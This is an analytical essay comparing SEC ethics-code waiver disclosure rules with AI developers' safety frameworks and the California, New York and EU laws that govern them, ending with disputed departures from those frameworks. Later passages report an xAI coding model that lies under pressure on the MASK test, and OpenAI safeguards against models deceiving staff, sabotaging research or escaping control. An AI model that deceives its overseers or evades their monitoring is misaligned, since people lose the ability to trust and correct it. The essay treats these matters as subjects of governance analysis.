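A company that fails to report a waiver under Item 5.05 violates the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires public companies to file regular reports. The SEC can bring a case for that failure without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone or that shareholders lost money. Investors usually have to sue under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main rule against securities fraud, and must prove much more.

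The SEC seems to have rarely used its power. Langevoort wrote in 2010 that there had been no high-profile section 406 cases, and none appears to have followed. Rodrigues and Stegemoller called the waiver requirement "currently unenforced".

### The safe harbour and other penalties

When the SEC expanded Form 8-K in 2004, it gave companies a safe harbour for events that are hard to judge within four days. Failing to report one of these events does not by itself count as fraud under Rule 10b-5. According to Posner, the protection ends when the company's next periodic report is due, and it never covers false statements in a report the company did file.

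The safe harbour's current list of protected items, in the eCFR's *Current reports on Form 8-K*, has ten entries, including Item 1.01, on material agreements, but not Item 5.05, on ethics-code waivers. Suppose a company signs a large contract with its finance chief's firm and reports neither the contract nor the waiver that allowed it. The safe harbour covers the failure to report the contract but not the failure to report the waiver. Investors suing over the waiver would still have to prove the other elements of fraud. The SEC wrote in 2004 that the safe harbour would not affect its ability to enforce the filing requirements, so it could pursue the company for both failures.

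A missed report can also make it harder to raise money. Form S-3 is a short registration form that lets established companies sell new securities quickly. As Posner explains, a company that files late on an unprotected item cannot use the form for 12 months, which could hurt more than a fine if the company was about to sell shares. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies keep the form after a single late filing if they filed within seven days of the deadline. That would help a company that miscounted the four days but not one that never reported its waiver.

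All these penalties depend on someone noticing that there was a waiver to report, which is hard when a company treats its decision as an approval and files nothing.

### United's flight to South Carolina

In December 2016 the SEC penalised the parent company of United Airlines over a flight that its chief executive had approved in breach of the company's ethics policies (*In the Matter of United Continental Holdings, Inc*, 2016). United consented to the order in a settlement.

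David Samson chaired the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which operates Newark airport, United's main East Coast hub. He had a house in South Carolina and wanted a direct flight from Newark to Columbia. Continental Airlines had dropped that route in 2009, before merging with United, and United's planners expected it to lose money again. But United wanted to lease about three acres at Newark for a maintenance hangar, which it estimated would be worth $47.5 million a year.

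The Port Authority's board was due to consider the lease on December 8, 2011. Around the time of the meeting, a United employee heard that Samson had joined an effort to take the lease off the agenda. A colleague replied, "SC flight influencing this?" United's chief executive approved the flight in a brief conversation, without consulting a lawyer or compliance officer, and the Port Authority approved the lease the same day.

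Both airlines' codes still applied after the merger, but nobody asked for a waiver under either one. United's code required the audit committee to approve a waiver for an executive officer, and the company had to disclose it promptly to the SEC or on its website. Continental's code required written approval in advance. Only the board or one of its committees could give that approval for an executive officer, and the company then had to tell its stockholders.

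The SEC did not charge United under section 406 or Item 5.05. It used two other provisions of the Exchange Act:

- Section 13(b)(2)(A) requires accurate records of a company's transactions. The written authorisation that United's policies called for did not exist, so its records were incomplete.
- Section 13(b)(2)(B) requires internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that a company uses its assets only as management has authorised. United's controls had not stopped the chief executive from approving the flight in breach of its policies.

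The officials quoted in the SEC's *United Settles Charges in Case of Flight Route to Benefit Public Official* (2016) did not mention waivers either. The SEC did not say why it left out Item 5.05, but the charge would have been difficult because nobody at United had formally permitted a departure from the codes. The SEC could have argued that the company's inaction was an implicit waiver, since the chief executive knew what he had approved. But it would have had to show that an officer's knowledge of his own breach counts, and when the reasonable period for acting on it had ended.

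United had no written policy on approving new routes. Debevoise's *Failure to Comply with Internal Corporate Processes and Policies* (2016) points out that the SEC still treated the chief executive's failure to follow normal practice and seek a waiver as evidence of weak controls. This approach could cover exceptions that nobody recorded, such as Kopper's stake in Chewco. But it applies to transactions and the use of company assets, so it would probably not cover a chief executive's undisclosed second job. It also depended on United's own policies requiring written authorisation, so the SEC would have had no missing document to find at a company that let its chief executive grant exceptions orally.

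United paid $2.4 million to the SEC and $2.25 million to federal prosecutors, who agreed not to prosecute if the company met their conditions. The flight lost about $945,000 before it ended in 2014. These costs total about $5.6 million, or 12% of what United expected the hangar to be worth in a single year. Individuals faced more serious consequences. Samson pleaded guilty to bribery, and some of the employees involved left United.

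### Hewlett-Packard and investors' lawsuits

Investors who sue over a broken ethics code have had little success. The best-known ruling concerns Mark Hurd, the chairman and chief executive of Hewlett-Packard (HP), who had publicly promoted the company's code after an earlier scandal. In June 2010 a former contractor's lawyer accused Hurd of sexual harassment. The board's investigation found no evidence of harassment but found that he had filed inaccurate expense reports and misled the directors about his relationship with the contractor. He resigned on August 6, and HP's shares fell 8.2% on the next trading day.

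A union retirement fund sued, arguing that HP's statements about its ethics were false because Hurd was breaking the code at the time. The trial judge, Tigar, dismissed the case in *Cement & Concrete Workers District Council Pension Fund v. Hewlett Packard Company* (2014). The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal in *Retail Wholesale Union v. Hewlett-Packard Co* (2017).

The appeals court called a code of conduct "inherently aspirational", according to The D&O Diary (2017), a blog on the liability of directors and officers. The court reasoned that a code describes how people should behave, not how they always do, so Hurd's behaviour could not prove it false. If it could, all corporate wrongdoing could become securities fraud. The court also found that HP had no duty to reveal Hurd's breaches, because promoting ethical conduct did not imply that nobody would violate the code.

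The disclosure rules that followed section 406 were supposed to tell investors about a company's ethical standards, but they gave HP a defence against investors who said they had relied on those standards. The court held that publishing the code could not have affected a reasonable investor's decision, because SEC regulations required HP to publish it. Strictly, the NYSE's rules, not the SEC's, required HP to have a code. Tigar had quoted an earlier decision that described adopting a code as "effectively mandatory".

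The court's reasoning is persuasive about secret misconduct but applies less well to an undisclosed waiver. Hurd had misled the board and left less than six weeks after the complaint arrived, so HP had no waiver to report. Tigar noted that HP had promised to act on violations and had done so. If the directors had learned of the false expense reports and quietly excused him, Item 5.05 would have required HP to disclose the waiver, and its promise to enforce the code would have been misleading.

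An earlier case, *Desai v. General Growth Properties, Inc* (Shadur, 2009), came closer to a waiver. Investors claimed that the chief executive of a real estate company had personally lent at least $100 million to its finance chief and its operations chief. The two executives allegedly needed the money to repay their brokers without selling their shares in the company. The investors said the loans violated the company's ethics policy. If they did, one condition for an implicit waiver was met, because the chief executive knew about the loans. But according to Tigar, the court rejected the argument that the executives had misled investors by publishing a code they were breaking.

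Even a clear failure to report a waiver might not support an investor's claim. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even when SEC rules require disclosure. An investor must identify something the company said that the missing information made misleading. Item 5.05's absence from the safe harbour therefore matters less in practice, at least in private lawsuits.

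Investors have a better chance in court when a company's statements are more specific. Tigar contrasted HP's code with cases in which companies made claims about their legal compliance or their main products. American Apparel had said it made diligent efforts to follow employment rules while employing hundreds of unauthorised workers. Goldman Sachs had called its research "unbiased" although its analysts allegedly had conflicts of interest. By the same logic, a statement such as "our board granted no waivers this year" could be proved false, though investors would still have to show that it mattered to them.

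### Three ways to repair the rule

Rodrigues and Stegemoller would replace waiver disclosure with a rule requiring companies to disclose immediately any related-party transaction with the chief executive, chief financial officer or chief accounting officer, even if the company's ethics code allowed it.

In *A Proposal to Revise the SEC Instructions for Reporting Waivers*, Mori proposes keeping the existing system but extending it to every approval that lets a senior officer take part in a transaction or activity that creates a conflict of interest.

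Langevoort supports a smaller change, which Rodrigues and Stegemoller had recommended as a minimum. Companies already have to report material insider contracts under Item 1.01, and the change would require them to identify those contracts as conflict-of-interest deals. Langevoort also wants the SEC to explain when such a deal is material.

The table shows how each proposal would apply to four decisions at the manufacturer from the warehouse example, assuming that an approval under the code is not a waiver and that a $4 million purchase is too small to be material to the company.

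| Decision | Current waiver rule | Disclose top officers' deals | Disclose approvals too | Flag material deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors approve the finance chief's $4 million sale under the code | No notice | Notice | Notice | No notice |
| The company deletes its conflict rules, then buys the building without a directors' vote | Notice of the amendment only | Notice of the sale | Notice of the amendment only | Notice of the amendment only |
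| Directors approve the finance chief's paid work for a competitor under the code | No notice | No notice | Notice | No notice |
| The board waives a share-trading blackout for the chief executive | Notice | No notice | Notice | Notice |

Requiring companies to disclose the deals themselves has a large advantage over the other proposals, because a company cannot avoid disclosure by rewriting its code. In the earlier cost example, the manufacturer removed its appraisal rule because two disclosed waivers would have cost $500,000, including $460,000 for bad publicity and its consequences. If it had to disclose the two deals under any code, it would bear that $460,000 even without the rule, and removing the rule would cost $810,000 instead of $350,000. Refusing both deals would still cost $600,000, so the cheapest option would be to keep the rule and disclose the two waivers, at $500,000.

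Manne nevertheless wrote on Truth on the Market that he would not require disclosure of all related-party deals above a certain size. Rodrigues and Stegemoller blamed weak enforcement for section 406's failure, while he blamed the incentive to adopt looser codes. If he is right, tougher enforcement of the present rule could make things worse, because a strict code would become more burdensome.

Manne did not explain his objection to the broader rule in that post, but his theory suggests a reason. Companies would look for other substitutes, such as splitting a deal to stay below the threshold, dealing with a less senior employee, or giving an officer higher pay in place of a profitable contract. They might also turn down good deals to avoid the publicity. These are real drawbacks, though most of the substitutes seem harder than changing a few words in an ethics code.

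Mori's proposal would close the gap between waivers and approvals, and it is the only one of the three that would extend disclosure to outside work and other conflicts that involve no deal with the company. The SEC could adopt it by changing its own instructions, whereas abolishing waiver disclosure for senior financial officers would require Congress to act. But Mori's proposal would apply only when the company approves something. Nothing would have to be disclosed if directors decided that an officer's stake in a supplier was not a conflict, or if the company stopped requiring officers to ask for approval.

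Flagging deals under Item 1.01 would cost little and would help investors find them, but it would leave out deals too small to be material. It also fits awkwardly with Langevoort's view that disclosure rules are useful mainly for the federal claim they give investors, since insiders will hide the worst deals anyway. Shareholders can also sue disloyal officers under state law, but he considers that remedy often inadequate. Yet Item 1.01 is in the safe harbour, which gives a company that leaves out an insider contract some protection from the federal claim.

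Langevoort also points out that a company misleads investors if it announces a waiver or approval but omits facts it knows that suggest the deal was unfair. After the HP and Macquarie rulings, such a claim depends heavily on what the company said. The brief notice that Item 5.05 requires contains little that anyone could prove false. If the notice also had to state the price, the basis for the valuation and the officer's expected profit, a dishonest company would have to put specific falsehoods in writing. Enron could have named Fastow and the LJM funds without misstating anything, but it could not have given an honest estimate of his profits without revealing the main fact it was hiding.

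Rodrigues and Stegemoller's proposal would be the best basis for such a notice because it would apply regardless of what a company's code allowed, but it would still cover only three officers. Langevoort thinks the most troubling conflicts are probably those of controlling shareholders, which section 406 also does not cover.

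## Who can override an AI safety framework and who must be told

At the largest AI developers, senior executives make the decisions, with advice from safety staff. California and the European Union regulate the frameworks these executives apply, and New York will from January 2027. None of the three requires a company to tell the public when its executives reject the safety staff's advice.

As with ethics codes, much depends on the company's own wording, since an override that the framework allows is not a breach.

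### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI set out its procedure in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group receives one report on what a model can do and another on the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk.

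The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone they designate. That person makes the release decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" a release by withholding its advice.

The group seems to have the final say on a few narrower questions. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is in doubt. But the framework gives leadership "all final decisions", so it is unclear whether the chief executive could overrule the group on these points too.

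Leadership appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. Within a year, a chief executive could therefore replace the members who raised objections, without overriding anyone.

The board can reverse a leadership decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports. However, when leadership rejects a recommendation, the framework does not require it to alert the committee. Enron's directors had a similar problem, although they had the power to make Fastow leave his funds. A reversal may also come too late to prevent harm.

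For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results, its reasons for releasing the model and any other decisive context. This account might mention a dispute over the release, but OpenAI does not promise to publish the group's recommendation, and it may redact or summarise what it does publish. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. They can also report suspected violations internally. OpenAI promises to investigate these reports and correct the problems it confirms, but not to announce them.

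The framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The acknowledgment resembles a waiver notice because the company would be announcing that it had relaxed a requirement, but the framework sets no deadline for it. A chief executive who rejected the advisory group's findings for any other reason would not have to acknowledge anything.

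### What changed after August 2026

When OpenAI announced the rewrite in August, it promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards in training as well as release. Several later documents describe parts of the new approach.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that gives staff more power to stop work. The system alerts the safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Stopping is therefore the default, and nobody has to persuade the chief executive first. OpenAI did not explain who could overrule the teams or order the work to resume.

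In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. It said it was still building towards full safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable.

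OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18. A summary in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff, and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them.

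The same summary describes a policy under which any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident. If people disagree, the advisory group decides, which gives it real power over what outsiders learn. But the policy covers safeguard failures and model misbehaviour. If the chief executive knowingly released a model against the group's advice, no safeguard would have failed, so the policy might not apply.

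OpenAI kept using the older framework during these changes. In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level, yet in September it placed Astra at that level under the existing framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the day before the November document, still organizes its assessment by the framework's tracked categories. The 2025 procedure therefore remains the best guide to who makes the final decision.

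An advisory group can judge only the risks that someone has measured, and it is less clear who prepares that evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

OpenAI has also shown that it can disclose a safety judgment quickly. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, reported that the company had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. That was faster than the four business days allowed for disclosing an ethics waiver. But OpenAI was announcing that it would be more careful, and a company has less reason to hurry when it is disclosing that it has set aside its own safety advice.

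### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers

Anthropic involves its board earlier. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and they had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Trust also has indirect power over the company because it chooses board members.

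Version 3 of Anthropic's framework added the stronger check that GovAI described. The board and the Trust must both give approval when the company argues that its model adds little to existing risk. Anthropic's leaders cannot proceed in these cases until both bodies agree, whereas OpenAI's board can reverse a decision after leadership has made it. Because Anthropic's requirement applies only to this argument, the wording of the report could determine whether the company needs the extra approval.

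In the 2024 version, Anthropic also said it would periodically release information about internal reports of possible non-compliance, which is close to a promise to disclose departures. It set no deadline, so the information could come long after a model's release.

Under Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, internal governance bodies review and approve the company's plan for a model that has reached a warning level. The framework does not name an individual who can overrule them. If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share information with the appropriate government authorities. The government would then learn about the danger, but not necessarily about any disagreement inside the company.

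Meta and Microsoft, in frameworks they published in February 2025, also left release decisions to senior leaders.

### Should leaders keep the final say?

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recommended removing leadership's power to override safety frameworks. The argument for this is that chief executives are responsible for revenue and compete with other companies. If they can also decide how much risk is acceptable, a promise not to release unsafe models is only as reliable as their judgment under pressure.

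Companies also have good reasons to keep a final decision-maker. An advisory group can be wrong, divided, or too slow in an emergency. Its members may know a lot about biological weapons but little about the effects of delaying a security fix. When one person decides, everyone knows whom to hold responsible. A chief executive with the final say can also make the company more cautious by refusing to release a model that the advisers consider safe.

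Removing leadership's power to override safety advisers might also lead it to pressure them in less visible ways. At OpenAI, leadership chooses the advisers. If their findings became binding, a chief executive would have more reason to appoint agreeable people or to press members before they reached a conclusion. A rejected recommendation at least leaves an internal record of the disagreement, whereas if advisers change their minds under pressure, the record shows only that they approved the release. Companies that relabelled waivers as approvals would have gained a similar advantage.

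A narrower reform would let leaders stop a release that the experts support, but not proceed with one that the experts oppose. Leaders could still act quickly when the danger is that the company does too much. The reform would not help if delay was dangerous, for example when a new model fixed a serious flaw in the old one. It would also need advisers whom the chief executive could not easily replace, perhaps appointed by the board for longer terms.

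In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) wrote that OpenAI was probably right to cancel the release of a model that did badly in alignment tests. But he argued that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. On this view, a binding internal committee would improve the procedure but still leave the decision with the wrong institution.

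### What California requires

SB 53's strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether safeguards are adequate, and governs these processes internally. The law does not specify who must make the decision about safeguards or whether anyone must be able to reverse it.

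Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explains that the law trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise, while public bodies check their claims. California still has to settle how detailed the frameworks should be. That choice will affect enforcement, because it is easier for the state to show that a company skipped a four-week test than that it failed to take "appropriate" care.

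Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for how good the justification must be, and it does not require the developer to publish the change before relying on it.

SB 53 treats departing from a framework differently from changing it. A developer must comply with its framework, so departing from it is a violation. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state's attorney general can bring the case. California has no equivalent of section 406, which lets a board waive its company's ethics code as long as the company discloses the waiver.

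It also has no rule requiring a company to announce an unlawful one. A developer that breaks its framework once does not have to publish a notice of the departure. Other duties may bring the facts out, but each has gaps:

- Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. A company that had skipped a required test would find this awkward to write. But a model that the company is still training, or uses only internally, does not need such a report.
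- The developer must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This goes to officials and concerns the risk, not who overruled whom.
- It must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A decision to ignore a safety rule is not an incident unless it leads to one of the events the law lists, such as a loss of control that injures someone.

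SB 53 also bans large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This ban could be more useful than the investor lawsuits over ethics codes. Hewlett-Packard won its case partly because the court regarded its code as aspirational. An AI developer in California could not easily use that defence, because the law requires it to follow its framework. The attorney general would also not have to prove that any investor lost money.

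The ban works best when a company makes a specific claim. Investigators can check a developer's announcement that it completed every test in its framework, but they can find little to disprove in a statement that it "takes safety seriously". A developer that departs from its framework without saying so may violate only the duty to comply, unless its silence makes something else it said misleading.

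Employees may be the most likely source of information about a hidden breach. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law to the attorney general and have reasonable cause to believe it occurred. Protection is less certain for an employee who reports an override that the framework allows, because they would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety.

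### The two documents at OpenAI

It also matters which framework OpenAI has departed from, because its *Frontier Governance Framework* is the only one that California's law requires.

This legal document overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but covers smaller disasters. It includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

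The older framework is stricter about when development must stop. In it, OpenAI promised that if a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity, it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The legal framework describes almost the same ability as "Tier 3" but doesn't require an automatic halt, and OpenAI may approve continued development if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. If OpenAI ignored the halt rule, California might struggle to show that the company had breached the framework the law enforces.

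The attorney general could reply that OpenAI wrote in the legal document that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and that it referred readers to the older one for details of how it decides on deployment. A court might treat at least those details as part of the legal framework. But this would help little against an override, because the older framework's procedure lets leadership reject the group's advice. The ban on misleading statements seems a better route, because it also covers what a company says elsewhere about managing catastrophic risk.

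The procedures for changing the documents differ too. OpenAI's lawyers oversee updates to the legal framework, and material ones go to the board's safety committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". OpenAI promises to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI's leadership decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework after the advisory group reviews them. The 2025 version of that framework contains a log of changes but sets no deadline for publishing future ones. A company that puts its strictest promises in a voluntary document can therefore loosen them without necessarily triggering the 30-day rule.

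### New York and the European Union

Ziosi notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach, including the duty to publish material changes with a justification within 30 days. It gives developers less time than California does to report safety incidents, 72 hours, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires a company to give separate notice of a one-time departure from its framework.

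The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office access to their framework, and to any update, within five business days of confirming it, but the public may see only a summary.

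The Code comes closest to dealing with one-off departures. Signatories must assess at least once a year whether they have followed their framework. OpenAI reads this as requiring it to draft and carry out a remediation plan if it finds that it has not. Neither California's law nor New York's has this step. But a yearly review is much slower than a notice within days, and the Code does not require companies to disclose departures publicly.

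The Code also requires a company to explain to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable. If the basis for that judgment later weakens, the company must update its report. OpenAI cites two examples, a serious incident and further training that materially changes what the model can do. This requirement could force a company to revisit a bad decision even if it never admits making an exception. But the duty depends on new evidence about the model, so the AI Office might still not learn that the company's own advisers had opposed the release.

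### Comparison with section 406

The table compares the rules for changing a code or framework and for departing from it once. The New York column describes the law due to take effect in January 2027.

| | Section 406 | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a notice? | An amendment or a waiver | A material change to the framework | A material change to the framework | A new or updated framework |
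| Who must decide? | Not specified, but the exchanges require the board or a committee for top officers' waivers | Not specified | Not specified | The company must assign responsibility for managing risk |
| How soon is notice due? | Four business days | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days |
| What must it contain? | The date and nature of the decision, and who received a waiver | The new text and a justification | The new text and a justification | The updated framework, with what changed and why |
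| Who receives it? | The public | The public | The public | The AI Office, with a public summary in some cases |
| Must the company announce a one-off departure? | Yes, if it is a waiver | No | No | No, but it must look for departures at least once a year |
| What is the penalty? | SEC enforcement | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

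The AI laws require a company to justify changes to its safety framework, while section 406 requires it only to describe changes to its ethics code. But section 406 requires much faster disclosure, and it is the only one of these rules that requires public notice when a company grants an exception without changing the text.

In the earlier example, the AI developer's framework requires four weeks of outside testing and a committee's approval before release. On Monday, March 1, 2027, two weeks into the test, the chief executive orders the release.

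If the framework allows no exceptions, the company has violated California's law. It must publish its usual report on the new model, and it must not pretend that the test was complete. But it does not have to disclose that the decision departed from the framework or name the person who made it. A rule like section 406 would have required it to disclose both by Friday, March 5.

If the framework instead states that the chief executive will decide "after considering the committee's advice", and that outside testing should last four weeks "where practicable", the same release on the same day might comply. The company would have no violation to hide, and outsiders might never learn that the committee had objected. Manne's theory predicts that companies will prefer such wording, and California law gives them a stronger reason to adopt it than section 406 gave the manufacturer. An AI developer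 that keeps a strict rule and overrides it risks a penalty as well as the publicity the manufacturer faced.

The company could also shorten the test from four weeks to one on March 1 and release the model on March 2. Under California law, it would then have until March 31 to publish the new rule and its justification. If it had signed the EU Code, the AI Office should have the new text by March 8. For most of the month, people could be using the model while the public still believed the four-week rule applied.

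In the last version, engineers give a few customers early access, and the head of safety notices but does nothing. The SEC would treat similar inaction by an executive officer as an implicit waiver, which the company must disclose. None of the AI laws has an equivalent rule. The early access may breach the framework, but unless it causes a reportable incident, the state will probably learn of it only if it investigates or an employee comes forward.

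### What section 406 would cover at a listed AI company

An AI company listed in the United States would have to follow the same ethics-code rules as any other listed company. For example, its code might prohibit the chief executive from owning part of a firm that sells electricity to its data centres. If the board made an exception, the company would have to disclose the waiver within four business days.

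If the same chief executive released a dangerous model against the advice of the safety committee, section 406 would normally not require the company to disclose the decision. A safety framework governs what the company does with its models, while section 406 concerns the conduct of particular officers. The chief executive may have no private interest in the release and may sincerely believe it is good for the company.

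There may be one exception, because a code of ethics must promote compliance with laws and SB 53 makes compliance with the framework a legal duty. If a chief executive ordered a release that broke the framework, investors could argue that this was also a material departure from the code's promise to obey the law. If the board approved the release, that might count as a waiver, and if another executive officer knew about it and did nothing, that might count as an implicit waiver.

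This argument fits the rule's wording better than it fits how companies apply it. Large companies break regulations fairly often and do not usually report each violation as a waiver of their ethics code. The company could answer that SB 53 places the duty on the developer, not on the chief executive personally. It could also argue that the departure was immaterial, or that leadership had interpreted the framework and found no breach. The SEC has rarely enforced the waiver rule in ordinary cases, so it seems unlikely to enforce it in such an unusual one.

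A company could bring safety decisions closer to section 406 by writing the framework into its code of ethics, for example by requiring executives to get the safety committee's consent before a release. A company listed on the New York Stock Exchange would then have to promptly disclose any board decision to waive that requirement for an executive officer. The SEC's rule would apply only if the provision related to one of the rule's five elements. But nothing requires a company to combine the two documents, and a company could avoid these notices by keeping them separate.

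Other securities rules might lead companies to disclose more. A listed company must disclose the risks that make its shares a speculative investment, and it must report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. It also takes a legal risk if it tells investors that no model goes on sale without the safety committee's approval and then makes an exception. But these rules are based on what matters to investors, who may profit for months from a release that endangers the public.

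## Disputed cases of AI companies departing from or rewriting their frameworks

No law required AI developers to announce one-off departures from their frameworks, so outsiders have had to find them by comparing frameworks with model reports and statements to journalists. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has done this for four large American companies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the group's case that OpenAI and Google evaded their own rules, xAI ignored one, and Anthropic weakened its policy. OpenAI and Google say their releases were proper. Anthropic has publicly defended its change, and xAI does not seem to have responded.

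### xAI's limit on dishonesty

On August 20, 2025, xAI, which develops the Grok models, published a framework that allows a model to be deployed only if it keeps "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" (xAI, 2025). This limit is meant to reduce the risk of losing control of a model.

MASK tests whether a model lies under pressure. Researchers first record the model's answer in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then ask neutrally to find out what it believes. The model counts as dishonest on that question if it has a consistent belief and its first answer explicitly contradicts that belief.

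Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for the company's new coding model, which xAI released anyway. xAI thought the high rate might come partly from safety training that taught the model to answer any request showing no clear intent to do something prohibited. It said the result raised no serious concerns because the model was for coding and the company did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The card does not mention the 50% limit.

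The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* complained that xAI had not directly acknowledged breaking its rule. In a later copy, the author wrote that xAI had not replied. According to Gallagher, xAI's position is that the limit did not apply to a coding model, but xAI did not claim this in the card. It explained why the score did not worry it, which is a reason for making an exception to the limit but does not show that the limit excluded coding models.

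The explanation is also weak, because xAI says in the same card that people can use the model for general chat. Gallagher also argues that the danger of losing control may be greater with a coding agent, which can take actions as well as answer questions. However, xAI ran the test without the tools the model would normally use, so the score may be a poor guide to how honestly it behaves while coding.

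This case most resembles a waiver, because the limit stayed in force and xAI released one model that exceeded it, for reasons specific to that model. But xAI has not said who made the decision, or whether anyone compared the score with the limit. If an executive noticed that the score exceeded the limit and did nothing, the release was closer to an ignored breach. The release could not have violated SB 53, which was not yet in force.

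A one-sentence waiver notice could have said that xAI had set aside its 50% limit for Grok Code Fast 1. Without one, readers had to find two documents and compare the numbers. They could do this only because the framework set a numerical limit and xAI published the model's score. If the framework had required "acceptable honesty", nobody could have shown that the model fell short.

The limit may have done little for safety. According to the blog post, MASK had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful model causes disaster by pursuing goals its developers did not intend. But a company that decides its limit is based on the wrong measure can amend it before the next release.

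Later scores show how much the details of a numerical rule matter. Microsoft's model catalogue entry *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* reports a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it does not. The sentence that set xAI's limit does not specify which setting counts. By April 2026, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company was using a modified version of MASK, so readers could no longer directly compare new scores with old ones.

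### OpenAI's "ambiguous" safeguard rule

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

For a model at this level, the Preparedness Framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" if the company uses the model internally on a large scale. These safeguards protect against the model deceiving staff, sabotaging research or escaping the company's control.

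OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a system that monitored the model's work inside the company. OpenAI conceded that the system could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a Safeguards Report on internal use, because it did not check actions as they happened. In a note, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that the model had this ability, but it also had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes.

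The phrase "in conjunction with" does appear in OpenAI's 2025 framework, in the table column that describes the risks of a High cyber model. The next column lists the required safeguards without repeating the condition. OpenAI reads the condition as applying to the safeguards too, because they exist to address that risk. Critics read the list of safeguards as written, without the condition.

Another part of the framework seems to support the critics. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI might use to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. OpenAI would have little reason to include this argument if a model without autonomy needed no safeguards against misalignment. The more natural reading is that the company has to make this case for each High cyber model, and can do so by showing that the model cannot act on its own for long.

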